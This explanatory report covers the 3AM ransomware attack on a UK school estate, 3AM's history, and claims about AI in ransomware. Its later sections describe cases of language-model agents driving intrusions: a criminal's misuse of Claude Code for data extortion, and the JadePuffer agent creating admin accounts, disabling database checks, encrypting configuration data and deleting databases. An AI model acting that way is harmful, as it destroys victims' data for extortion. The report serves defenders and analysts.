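# The 3AM ransomware attack on a UK school estate and the evidence that AI took part (September to December 2026)

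## Ransomware, Windows networks and schools

In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation broke into the network of a UK school estate (a group of schools under one IT administration), then linked the estate's separate Windows domains and encrypted 37 machines. In an investigation published on 3 November, the security company Bitdefender argued that a person and a language model had shared the hands-on work. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that this was the first such case the company had documented in Europe.

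Bitdefender's Marius Baciu found nothing novel in the attacker's toolkit (*3AM Hits European Schools*). To follow the case, a reader mostly needs to know how ordinary ransomware attacks work and how the ordinary Windows networks they spread through are organised.

### The ransomware trade

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The encryptor, the program that locks the files, is cheap. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency issued in September 2023, reports that one seller listed the source code of a family called Dharma for as little as $2,000. Getting into an organisation's network, and reaching enough of its machines to make it pay, takes far more work. Some criminals now supply the encryptor while others carry out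 the break-ins.

In ransomware-as-a-service, operators supply the malware and the payment site, and affiliates carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. The operator typically runs a web portal where affiliates can generate a fresh copy of the encryptor with its own keys, and often a chat system for negotiating with victims. Affiliates keep most of the money because they do most of the work, both finding a way into the network and carrying out the attack inside it. According to the NCSC, the operator's share was about 45% until competition pushed it down. Operators may not immediately know which affiliate carried out an attack. LockBit's operators at first denied responsibility for the attack on Royal Mail, then changed their account once they had worked out which affiliate had done it. A brand name on a ransom note therefore identifies the supplier of the encryptor, but not who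 broke in.

Affiliates also change suppliers. RansomHub, the dominant operation at the start of 2025, shut down that April, and its affiliates quickly moved to rivals such as Qilin, Akira and DragonForce, according to Symantec and Carbon Black's white paper *Ransomware 2026*. Despite the shutdown, the paper's count of attacks that ransomware groups claimed on their own websites rose slightly, from 4,701 in 2024 to 4,737 in 2025.

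Attackers use those websites, known as leak sites, to put a second kind of pressure on victims. Because a victim with good backups can restore its files without buying the key, many affiliates copy data out before they encrypt anything and threaten to publish it, which backups cannot prevent. This is called double extortion. Some groups have stopped using encryption and only steal data. Symantec and Carbon Black's total for 2025 rises to 6,182 when theft-only attacks are included, 23% more than in 2024. All such totals are incomplete because victims who pay do not appear on the leak sites.

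### A network of three schools

Suppose one group runs three schools, Ash, Beech and Cedar. Each built its own network before it joined the group, and each still has its own Active Directory domain, a Windows directory of accounts and computers that are managed together. The directory stores details such as users' names and passwords, and a server called a domain controller checks logons against it. A teacher at Ash can log on to any classroom computer there with the same password, but she can't log on at Beech because its directory has no record of her.

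An account's rights determine what its user can do. The teacher's account can open her own files and the staff folders. Anyone with the password to a single account in the Domain Admins group controls Ash's whole domain, and can install software on any machine in it, reset anyone's password and create more accounts, including more administrators.

If the group wants Ash staff to use files at Beech, an administrator can set up a domain trust, a link that lets accounts from one domain log on in another. If Beech trusts Ash, Ash accounts can log on at Beech, but this does not let Beech accounts log on at Ash. Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory* explains that a two-way trust is two one-way trusts in opposite directions. Domains that an organisation creates together, in what Microsoft calls a forest, trust each other automatically. Ash, Beech and Cedar set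 up their domains separately, so an administrator has to create each trust manually.

To set up a trust, an administrator must ensure that computers in each domain can look up the names of computers in the other and that both sides hold the same trust password. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Trusts*, only Domain Admins can manage trusts, so an intruder who links Ash to Beech will normally have administrator credentials at both schools already. The trust makes those credentials more useful because a single account can then serve for both schools. However, the trust only allows Beech to recognise the Ash account. Someone at Beech, or someone with an administrator's password there, must still give the account permission to open files or run machines.

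The group also keeps a backup server, which copies files from all three schools every night. The server stores the passwords it needs to access the machines it copies, often for accounts with broad access. An attacker might target it to steal those passwords or to destroy the copies the schools would need to recover. Symantec and Carbon Black report that in October 2024 the Akira and Fog ransomware groups began targeting vulnerable servers running Veeam, a widely used backup product.

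Most of the group's computers run an endpoint agent, security software that records activity on a machine and can block it. One old computer in a Cedar storeroom is "unmanaged", meaning it has no agent, so an intruder can work from it without leaving that kind of record there. The agent on a managed machine can still record commands sent from the storeroom computer, so an investigator may see the commands but not the program or person that sent them.

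### From entry to encryption

Most attackers find their first way into a network opportunistically, according to the NCSC. They scan the internet for devices with known flaws, try common or previously leaked passwords, or send phishing emails, and only later look at whose network they have reached. Working attack code for a critical flaw usually circulates on criminal forums within a week of the maker releasing a fix. Middlemen called initial access brokers test the more promising ways in and resell them for thousands of dollars each. In the invented group, Ash's remote-access server was missing an update, a broker noticed, and an affiliate bought the access.

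The first account the affiliate controls may have few rights, so the affiliate next searches the machines within reach for stored passwords, and tries the backup server. With an administrator's password, the affiliate can log on to one machine after another, perhaps creating a spare administrator account in case a technician resets the stolen one. If the group's technician uses one password at all three schools, the password stolen at Ash also gives the affiliate control of Beech and Cedar.

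Then the affiliate copies data from the network that might embarrass the victim or expose it to a fine, such as payroll files and pupils' records. Encryption is the last step. The affiliate tries to switch off the endpoint agents, deletes any backups within reach and starts the encryptor on as many machines as possible. Many organisations discover the intruder only at this point.

The delay also gives defenders time to stop the attack, since files remain usable until the encryptor runs. Symantec and Carbon Black report that defenders now stop many attacks before that stage, and credit better security software and wider knowledge of how these criminals work. Different criminals may handle different stages and sell the results to one another, which complicates investigations. According to the NCSC, it is often impossible to attribute an incident to a single actor.

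### Living off the land

An attacker can do much of the work between entry and encryption without malware, by using tools already installed on the victim's machines. This is called living off the land, and Windows includes many suitable tools. PowerShell is a command shell and scripting language. Netsh changes network and firewall settings, reg edits the database in which Windows keeps its configuration, and rundll32 runs code stored in library files. Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) lets an administrator at one computer run commands on another. The technician at Ash may use several of these in a normal week, and an intruder with the technician's password can use them in the same way.

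Baciu cites an analysis that Bitdefender published in June 2025. The company examined about 700,000 security incidents and found that attackers used built-in tools in 84% of the high-severity attacks. According to its article in The Hacker News (2025), it grouped related events into incidents, then examined the whole chain of commands in each. A check against its managed detection service, whose staff monitor customers' networks, gave 85%. Netsh appeared in a third of the major attacks. KBI.Media's version of the article, *How Analysing 700,000 Security Incidents Helped Our Understanding*, lists PowerShell, reg, the C# compiler csc and rundll32 as the other four of the five most abused tools.

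The 84% is easy to overinterpret because it includes attacks that used built-in tools for only a single step. Both samples come from one vendor's customers, and Bitdefender did the research while developing a product that restricts these tools. Still, the difficulty Bitdefender describes is real. PowerShell was active on 73% of all machines in the data, partly because ordinary applications run it in the background, so an alarm at every use would overwhelm a small IT team. The leader of the BlackBasta ransomware group described the advantage for attackers: "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected."

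### Agents and agentic loops

A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. It can write a Windows command but cannot run one by itself. A language model agent combines a model with software that carries out what the model writes. This software is usually an agentic loop, a program that runs the model's command, sends the result back to the model, and repeats with the next command.

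If the technician at Beech asks an agent to find out why a classroom computer cannot print, the program passes the request to the model, which returns a command to test the connection to the printer. The program runs the command and sends back the output, an unknown-name error. The model then returns a command to check how the computer looks up names, and the program runs it. This continues until the printer works or the technician stops it. The model chooses every command after the technician sets the goal. She could also do without the program by pasting each command and error message across by hand, but this would be slower.

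An intruder can use the same arrangement with a different goal. Baciu calls this an AI-operated attack, in which a model runs the intrusion, choosing commands and adjusting to the results. Baciu distinguishes it from two older criminal uses of AI: AI-generated attacks, in which a model writes the malware, and AI-assisted attacks, in which people build the tools and use a model to work faster. Bitdefender calls the school case a hybrid attack because it believes a person did some of the hands-on work and a model did the rest.

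### Why schools are exposed

Groups of schools tend to inherit their networks from the schools that join them. The NCSC observes that security controls are hard to apply across complex IT estates, particularly after mergers and acquisitions, and a group that has absorbed Ash, Beech and Cedar is in a similar position. Sharing IT saves money, but it can also let an attacker reach more systems with one stolen password.

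Few people look after these networks. The government's main evidence is the education annex to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office published on 30 April 2026. "Cyber security as such in the school is me," a member of staff at one primary school told the interviewers. Another could not justify throwing out old machines that could still be upgraded, although new ones would have been safer in the long run. Secondary schools complained that the price of security products had risen faster than their funding. Schools also hold sensitive records on children and staff, and the security company NCC Group says the volume of personal data is one reason education attracts criminals.

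For the survey, interviewers telephoned 273 state primary schools and 222 state secondary schools between August and December 2025. The table compares some of their answers with those of 2,112 businesses.

| DSIT survey, 2025/2026 | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months | 49% | 73% | 43% |
| Of those, identified phishing | 90% | 96% | 88% |
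| Of those, identified ransomware | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Use specific tools for security monitoring | 51% | 66% | 32% |
| Have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 45% | 62% | 34% |
| Use an outside provider to manage cyber security | 77% | 54% | 48% |

The figure for secondary schools was 60% a year earlier, and DSIT treats the rise as statistically significant. Schools do better than businesses on monitoring and updates, so some of the gap in the first row may reflect schools noticing more breaches, since the survey counts only those that organisations identify themselves. Most of those breaches involved phishing, and a phishing email caught by a filter is far less serious than ransomware encrypting a network.

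The ransomware row is based on small samples, because it covers only the 135 primaries and 163 secondaries that had identified a breach. The 6% for secondaries therefore represents nine or ten schools, or about 4% of all secondaries surveyed. The zero for primaries is also uncertain. If 2% of primaries that identified a breach had suffered a ransomware attack, a sample of 135 would still contain none about one time in fifteen. The annex's figures are not official statistics, and private schools are counted in the business sample.

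Other counts show that such attacks happen regularly, but not how common they are. The Department for Education's *Cyber security and the education sector* says victims reported more than 80 ransomware attacks on UK education to the data protection regulator in 2024, and warns that many schools lack the tools to detect an intruder. NCC Group counted 101 attacks on educational institutions worldwide between January and May 2026. It calls education one of the most consistently targeted sectors, but those attacks made up only 2.7% of the ransomware activity in its data. That share fits the NCSC's description of criminals who mostly take whatever access comes up for sale.

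## The 3AM ransomware operation, 2023 to August 2026

3AM first came to public notice in September 2023. According to Symantec's *3AM*, an affiliate tried to run LockBit, one of the most widely used ransomware families of the time, on a victim's network. When the victim's defences blocked LockBit, the affiliate switched to 3AM, an encryptor that Symantec had not seen before. The defences blocked 3AM on two of the three machines it reached.

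The affiliate prepared in ordinary ways, listing servers and logged-on users, creating a new account to keep access, and copying files out with an old file transfer program. The affiliate also used Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks that criminals often pirate to control machines remotely. Symantec did not report how the affiliate got in.

This was not the first 3AM attack. Ilascu wrote in *Hackers use new 3AM ransomware to save failed LockBit attack* that the news site BleepingComputer knew of one in February 2023 but could not obtain a sample of the malware. The technical record therefore starts in September, seven months after the first known attack.

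### The encryptor and the early victims

3AM's developers wrote the encryptor in Rust, a programming language that ransomware developers had begun to adopt about two years earlier. *ThreeAM ransomware* (2023), a report by the French security company Intrinsec, says the language appeals to them because Rust programs run fast, work on several operating systems and are harder for researchers to take apart.

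The encryptor first tries to stop a long list of backup and security services, and clears Windows event logs that an investigator might want. It then encrypts files, gives the encrypted files the ending ".threeamtime", deletes the originals and leaves a ransom note in each folder. The note opens with a joke about 3 a.m. as "the time of mysticism". Finally, the encryptor deletes the snapshots that Windows can use to restore earlier versions of files.

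When starting the program, the attacker chooses whether it encrypts the machine it is running on or files on other machines across the network. The attacker can also choose which parts of each file to encrypt, encrypting less to finish faster. In its *Ransomware* tracker, WatchGuard infers from these options that a person sets up each attack by hand, but it had no sample to examine and relied on Symantec's description.

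Intrinsec counted about a dozen victims between mid-September and late October 2023, mainly in the United States, and ten of them had no more than 50 employees. The operators also experimented with ways to embarrass victims. On 10 August 2023 an account on X replied to posts by a small American marketing company and some of its followers with links to the leak site. It posted 86 replies, sometimes several in a minute, and Intrinsec concluded that a bot was writing them. Ilascu's *Researchers link 3AM ransomware to Conti, Royal cybercrime gangs* reported in January 2024 that the operators appeared to have tried this on only one victim. They may have been disappointed with the results.

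### The faked IT call of early 2025

Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* gives the fullest account of a 3AM attack before the school case. The security company helped the unnamed victim in the first quarter of 2025. The attacker had already collected staff email addresses and the IT department's phone number. On the first day, one employee received 24 unwanted emails in three minutes because the attacker had signed the address up to mailing lists. As the emails arrived, the attacker phoned the employee, faking the IT department's number, and offered to deal with the problem. The employee granted remote access through Quick Assist, a support tool that comes with Windows.

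The attacker used that access to start a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the employee's real one. The virtual machine already contained a backdoor called QDoor. The endpoint agent on the real computer could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so the attacker now had a hidden way into the network and could end the Quick Assist session.

Within five hours the attacker had taken over a service account, an account that software uses to log on, and was running commands on a server. The attacker created an administrator account there and installed a commercial remote management tool. The attacker then took over a domain administrator's account and used it to reach nine other machines. Sophos found no evidence of how the attacker obtained that account. Early on the second day, the attacker shut down the virtual machine and continued using Remote Desktop, the management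 tool and WMI.

From the third day, the attack went less well. The victim required a second proof of identity for every Remote Desktop logon, and the attacker tried and failed three times to uninstall the software that enforced this. The attacker also failed to disable the endpoint agents on two servers, and on the fifth day the agents blocked two new copies of QDoor. But the extra logon check did not cover commands sent through WMI or PowerShell, and it did not prevent data theft. On the third day, the attacker installed a file synchronisation program on two machines and uploaded about 868 GB to a cloud storage service.

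On the ninth day the attacker found the one server without an endpoint agent. The attacker ran 3AM from there and tried to encrypt files on 88 computers across the network. The agents on the protected machines detected and blocked the encryption, so the damage was mostly limited to the unprotected server.

Sophos sells the agent that it credits with stopping the encryption, so its report is also an advertisement. Sophos is still fairly candid that an attacker with a domain administrator's account spent nine days on the network and took enough data to threaten to publish it, although the encryption largely failed.

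Sophos also found more than 55 attempted attacks using a similar method, by several groups of attackers. Microsoft had described the method in May 2024, in attacks by a group it calls Storm-1811. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, Sophos documented more than 15 incidents involving two other groups, and further searching uncovered the more than 55 attempts. Those callers typically used Microsoft Teams and posed as technical support, whereas the 3AM attacker phoned and appeared to be calling from the victim's own IT department. The 55 attempts show that the technique was spreading, but not how often 3AM affiliates used it.

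### Conti, Royal and BlackSuit

Several security companies consider 3AM a descendant of Conti, the largest ransomware operation from 2020 until it closed in May 2022 after its internal messages were leaked. Some of Conti's members then formed Royal, which BlackSuit later replaced. Symantec, the first to analyse 3AM, noticed that some of the encryptor's options closely resembled Conti's, but called 3AM a completely new family and said that any links to known criminal organisations were unclear.

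Intrinsec made the main case for a connection, based largely on evidence from servers. It found a copy of 3AM's leak site at an ordinary internet address belonging to Cherry Servers, a Lithuanian hosting company. It then searched for other machines that gave the same distinctive response and found 27, nearly all at the same company. Six resembled servers that another security firm, Bridewell, had linked to the BlackCat ransomware operation, and BlackCat's servers used the same range of addresses. Intrinsec believed that BlackCat worked under Royal's leader.

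Intrinsec then examined the addresses that Symantec had published from the failed LockBit attack. One machine had an identifying name that also appeared in malicious activity from mid-2022. Some of that activity involved IcedID, malware that Royal and Conti crews had used to get into networks. From all this, Intrinsec judged it "likely" that 3AM worked under the former Team 2 of the reorganised Conti syndicate, which had become Royal.

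Neither set of servers is strong evidence. Many unrelated customers rent machines from Cherry Servers, and Intrinsec itself notes that Gamaredon, a Russia-linked group that attacks Ukraine, was among them. DomainTools' *Mapping Hidden Alliances in Russian-Affiliated Ransomware* points out that such overlaps can occur because groups pool resources, but also because they use the same criminal-friendly host or because one affiliate has reused equipment. The second set came from an attack by an affiliate who had tried LockBit first, so those servers may show whom that affiliate worked with before and nothing about the people who run 3AM.

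Later accounts made the claim stronger but added little support for it. Sophos wrote in 2025 that Intrinsec and others had assessed 3AM to be "a rebranding" of BlackSuit and Royal, a stronger claim than Intrinsec had made. In June, Red Piranha (2026) described Sophos's work as an independent analysis that had reached the same conclusion, although Sophos had credited the conclusion to Intrinsec. Blackpoint Cyber's *ThreeAM Ransomware* (2025) calls 3AM a likely rebrand of Royal and BlackSuit in its summary, but its section on associations says it is not known whether 3AM is a rebrand or the work of former members.

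Sophos found some connections of its own. The QDoor backdoor contacted an address that investigators had also seen in a BlackSuit attack and in an attack involving Lynx, another ransomware family. The attacker gave a scheduled task a name that appears in a Conti manual, and leaked chat logs from the BlackBasta group contain references to 3AM and a script for fake support calls. This is good reason to suspect that the 2025 attacker had contacts in those groups or learned from their material. It is weaker evidence of a shared owner, since a disgruntled affiliate leaked the Conti manual in 2021 and anyone could have copied the name.

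A rebrand also fits the dates badly. A criminal group usually drops its old name when it rebrands, but 3AM and BlackSuit operated at the same time. Arete's *Understanding BlackSuit Ransomware* dates the company's first sighting of BlackSuit to May 2023, three months after the earliest known 3AM attack, and ranks BlackSuit as the third most active group in the first quarter of 2024. Arete also describes BlackSuit as a private group without affiliates, while 3AM depends on them. The evidence linking BlackSuit to Royal is much stronger, because their encryptors share a significant amount of code, and nobody has published a comparable match for 3AM.

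Researchers also disagree about Royal's origins. Trend Micro's *Conti Team One Splinter Group Resurfaces as Royal Ransomware* (2022) traces Royal to Conti's Team One through an earlier ransomware called Zeon, whereas Intrinsec traces it to Team 2. Orange Cyberdefense, another security company, connected 3AM directly to Zeon, but Intrinsec found no public evidence for this, and Blackpoint Cyber still knew of none two years later. Some contact between 3AM's affiliates and former Conti members is plausible, even probable, but the evidence does not show that 3AM is a new name for Royal or BlackSuit.

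### Size and victims

Ilascu found 19 victims on 3AM's leak site in January 2024. By mid-June 2026, Ransomware.live's *Threeam / 3am* listed 85 victims in 20 countries. A second tracker, RansomLook's *3am* page, had counted 96 posts on the leak site by the end of August, the latest dated 29 August.

3AM has been a small but durable operation. Its 96 posts in about three years average fewer than three a month. Blackpoint Cyber counted 32 victims between October 2024 and September 2025, less than 1% of the number that all ransomware groups claim in a typical recent year. In late November 2026, Ransomware.live ranked 3AM 75th of 392 groups by number of victims. By then 3AM had lasted more than three years, although Symantec had noted in its first report that most new ransomware families disappear quickly.

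The monthly pace is harder to judge because the operators publish in batches. Red Piranha recorded 12 victims posted on 12 June 2026 and none in the six days before. Posts also lag behind attacks, by an average of 64 days in June and 86 by late November, according to Ransomware.live. A month with few posts on the leak site may therefore follow one in which affiliates carried out many attacks.

3AM is a small operation, but attacks it has claimed did a lot of harm. In March 2024 it claimed an attack on Kootenai Health, an American healthcare provider, and later published a 22 GB archive. SecurityWeek reports that the breach affected 464,088 people. 3AM also claimed a November 2024 ransomware attack on Hoboken, New Jersey, according to Hoboken Girl's *Hoboken City Hall Ransomware Attack Update*, which cites NJ.com. CBS News' *Hoboken, N.J. hit with ransomware cyberattack, officials say* reports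 that the attack closed City Hall, shut down online services and cancelled municipal court.

3AM never specialised in schools. Blackpoint Cyber counted ten victims in healthcare, its largest category, and two in education. Of the 100 victims that Ransomware.live had listed by late November 2026, three were in education, while manufacturing and professional services had 20 each. WatchGuard's list of 39 victims includes five in the UK, one of them an educational institution.

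### Different affiliates, different methods

The attackers in the Symantec and Sophos cases used the same encryptor and followed the usual order of a ransomware attack, but otherwise had little in common. In the Symantec case, the attacker relied on Cobalt Strike and turned to 3AM only when LockBit failed. WatchGuard infers from this that the affiliate used several ransomware services and that 3AM was its next choice. In the Sophos case, the attacker researched a particular employee, made a convincing phone call and hid a backdoor in a virtual machine.

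Affiliates also move between operations, so a typical "3AM attack" is hard to define. The intruder in the school network in September 2026, whom Baciu identifies only as a 3AM affiliate, may never have dealt with either of the earlier attackers. The faked IT call of 2025 is therefore not evidence of how that intruder got in. If a language model did help to run the school attack, that would show only how one affiliate worked, and other 3AM affiliates might never have used one.

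## AI in ransomware attacks before the report, 2025 to October 2026

By the time Bitdefender published its investigation in November 2026, researchers and security companies had been making claims about AI-run ransomware for more than a year. The evidence for those claims varied widely. One team labelled whole criminal groups as AI users and counted everything the groups did, while another had recordings of the commands an attacker sent. The claims that held up best came from people who could examine a model's work in a particular attack. People who repeated even those claims tended to exaggerate them, usually by leaving out the person who had set up the attack.

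### The 80% figure

The most quoted figure on AI in ransomware attacks came from a working paper dated 10 April 2025, by two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminals. Its executive summary made the stronger claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

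Those claims differ because a gang that sometimes uses a chatbot to tidy up its phishing emails is arguably AI-enabled, even though AI may have no part in most of its attacks. The paper's table of AI-enabled ransomware groups lists eight, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues appear to have counted every attack by each group, whether or not it involved AI.

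The headline figure's total of 2,811 "recorded ransomware events" is also odd, because it seems to cover only the 2024 attacks by ten groups, although the paper sometimes describes it as covering 2023 as well. Another table in the paper gives yearly totals for the ten ransomware groups that the team most associated with AI, and its 2024 column adds up to 2,811. Eight of these groups are the ones in the first table, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. The total leaves out every other ransomware group, whereas Symantec and Carbon Black's count for 2024 was 4,701. The second table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated", so the same method could just as easily have produced 100%.

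The team also had little reason to label most of the eight groups as AI users. It gave one reference for each group, and only two of the titles mention AI. One is a warning that Akira was poised to use AI in 2025, after the attacks in question. The other is a report by the security company Check Point on FunkSec, whose 74 attacks make up about 3% of the 2,272. The evidence was better for some of the state-backed hackers on the paper's longer list of 29 AI users, because Microsoft and OpenAI had caught them using language models, but the ransomware totals include no attacks by those hackers.

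Some of the paper's examples are unconvincing. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks, but both spread in fixed ways that their developers had programmed. It also credits a version of LockBit with using AI models to choose when to start encrypting, often at night or at weekends. Attackers hardly need AI to choose those times, when fewer IT staff are working.

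The 80% figure nevertheless spread. CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025), from the MIT Sloan research group that issued the paper, said that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and described agents running whole campaigns, from the first search of a network to the extortion. The figure covered attacks by groups that might have used AI for something, but these accounts presented them as attacks that AI carried out.

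According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security researchers who followed ransomware groups were scathing. Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the methods. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics also complained that the paper cited malware that had been inactive for years and that its authors never explained how they had established that AI was involved. Beaumont thought the paper resembled marketing more than science. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based security products and stood to gain from the result.

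MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Some ransomware groups surely used language models in 2024, but the paper gives no basis for estimating how many did or how often.

### A coding agent and a university prototype

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The agent helped to break into networks, choose which data to take and word the demands. The criminal did not encrypt any data, so this was not ransomware by a strict definition. Mugglehead, a news site, later wrote of "dozens of victims".

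Anthropic had unusually good evidence of what had happened because the criminal used its own service. Outsiders had to trust its account of its records. But Anthropic had said from the start that a criminal was using an agent, so a person's involvement did not contradict its claim.

The same month, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. The program sent prewritten instructions to a freely available language model, which wrote short scripts to search a victim's files, copy them and encrypt them. The program then ran the scripts. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, but had not seen anyone use the program in an attack. It warned at the time that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, though some of the coverage was less cautious.

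About a week later, PromptLock was identified as a prototype that researchers at New York University had built to study whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET continued to call it the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which is defensible if ransomware means a type of program, but PromptLock was not evidence that criminals had begun using such programs.

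### JadePuffer

Unlike PromptLock, JadePuffer had a victim. On 1 July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the security company Sysdig considered the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end. Michael Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which uses the name JadePuffer for the operator behind the attack. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, dates the attack to late June.

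The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had already disrupted what it called a largely AI-run espionage campaign. If Clark was right, the new development was that this agent also encrypted a victim's data and left a ransom note.

The attack involved two servers. The first ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models, and had a known flaw that let anyone on the internet run code on it without logging in. The agent searched this server for passwords and keys, including keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, looked for other systems it could reach and got into a file store that still used its default password. It also set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

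Sysdig could follow this closely because every command arrived at the Langflow server as a small Python program, or payload. Clark refers to a "jail" on that server and to planted text, which suggests the server was a decoy, although the report never calls it one.

The second server, the real target, held an organisation's working databases and ran Nacos, a service that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in to the server's database with the password for the database's most powerful account. Sysdig had not seen the agent find this password, and Clark acknowledged that its origin was unknown.

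From there the agent tried to take over Nacos in several ways at once. One of them, creating a new administrator account, led to the best-known episode in the case.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created an administrator account |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in to it and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried a default login and prepared a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again by a different method |
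| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

Nacos stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. The agent's first payload had relied on a separate program to make the hash. According to Clark, this program probably failed to run, leaving the new account with a blank hash that no password would match. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, the agent sent a payload that made the hash directly, removed the broken account and replaced it, in 15 lines of code.

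Clark considered this the most precise evidence of autonomy, because a person would need much longer to read the error, find its cause and write the correction. It is good evidence that a model wrote the correction, but slightly weaker evidence that nobody was at the keyboard, since someone pasting errors into a chatbot and copying the code back might manage one such exchange in half a minute. But Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct payloads, which included similar corrections. When the file store replied in a different data format from the one requested, the next payload could read it. When the database refused to delete some data because other data depended on it, the next payload turned off that check first. An agentic loop explains this sequence better than copying and pasting or a fixed script, because a person could hardly have kept up that pace by hand, and whoever wrote the script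 would have had to foresee each failure.

Clark's other evidence is more mixed. The payloads were full of plain-language comments, including notes on which databases offered the best return. Language models habitually annotate commands that will be used only once, which people rarely do. The comments suggest that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked for it and run it by hand. Clark recommends that defenders look for such comments, but they may not remain a useful clue, because an attacker can tell a model to leave them out.

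Clark also reported that the attacker had acted on planted text more than once, in sessions weeks apart, in a way that made sense only if the attacker had read and understood it. This would rule out a simple scanning program but would not by itself rule out a person. Clark did not disclose the text or what the attacker did in response.

### A botched extortion

After taking over Nacos, the agent encrypted 1,342 of its configuration items, which are stored settings that other programs depend on, and deleted the originals. It used an encryption function built into the database software, a form of living off the land, so JadePuffer did not need an encryptor like the one 3AM supplies to its affiliates. The agent left a ransom note in a new table, and two minutes later replaced it with one that included the number of encrypted items. It then began deleting whole databases.

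All 1,342 items were entries in one service on one server, so the number is not directly comparable with the 37 machines in the school case. Losing them could still do great harm, because applications across an organisation may stop working without their settings.

The extortion was badly executed. The payload generated a random key, displayed it once, and did not save or send it. Clark concluded that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying, although an operator who kept a log of the agent's output might still have had the key. According to a comment in one payload, the deleted databases had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The ransom note also described stronger encryption than the database normally uses.

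The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to a live wallet that had received about 46 bitcoin over its history, and the operator may have supplied it deliberately. Clark could not tell which had happened because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. The report lists the address among four "independent lines of evidence" that a model drove the attack, but it is weak evidence because it fits both explanations.

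These mistakes make it more plausible that an agent was working with little supervision. An experienced ransomware affiliate would normally check that the key survived and that the payment address was correct, because the ransom depends on both. The mistakes also mean that the agent carried out the destructive part of the operation better than the part meant to earn money.

### The person behind the agent

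By 6 July, The Next Web was describing the case in a headline as a full ransomware attack with "no human at the keyboard". OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents, recorded that the agent had encrypted or deleted the data "without human intervention". The security company Expel responded more calmly in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

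Clark clarified that a person had organised the attack. According to ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, this person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim, and the language model did the rest. CyberScoop also reported that the agent had not carried out every step. The person presumably supplied the database password, which Sysdig never saw the agent find.

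Clark's original report did not quite contradict this. It described JadePuffer as an operator that used an AI agent, and it acknowledged that the origin of the password was unknown. But it called the campaign "fully automated" and contrasted it with earlier ransomware, which had always had a person at the keyboard or at least writing the script, so readers could reasonably conclude that nobody had been involved.

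The person contributed a lot. Access brokers make a living from finding ways in, and the password to a database's most powerful account gives an intruder control of everything in that database. The case supports the view that an agent could do much of the technical work once it had a victim and a password, including work its operator might not have known how to do. Clark's argument that the skill needed to run ransomware had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent" goes further than the evidence, since this agent started with a chosen victim and, it seems, the most valuable password.

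Some of the wider conclusions about speed also had little evidence behind them. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that defenders now had seconds, not hours, between the first warning and serious damage. But the 31 seconds was only the time the agent took to fix one failed login. It spent about eight minutes just testing whether it could break out of the database into the underlying machine, and Clark did not say how long the whole attack took. Sally Vincent of Exabeam, another security company, said, more modestly, that AI makes it faster to exploit systems whose owners have not fixed known flaws. That fits the facts better, because one of the agent's ways into Nacos was a flaw dating from 2021.

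On 20 July, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a second JadePuffer campaign. The first attack had needed only the database's own functions, but the second used a purpose-built program called ENCFORGE, which destroys the files in which organisations store their AI models. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, considered the individual techniques unremarkable but was struck that the attackers had developed new tools in about three weeks. It argued that a shortage of people able to carry out every stage of an attack had long limited the supply of ransomware, and that an agent could now fill the gap. Two campaigns by one operator are weak evidence for a claim about ransomware in general, but the second makes it less likely that the first was a one-off experiment.

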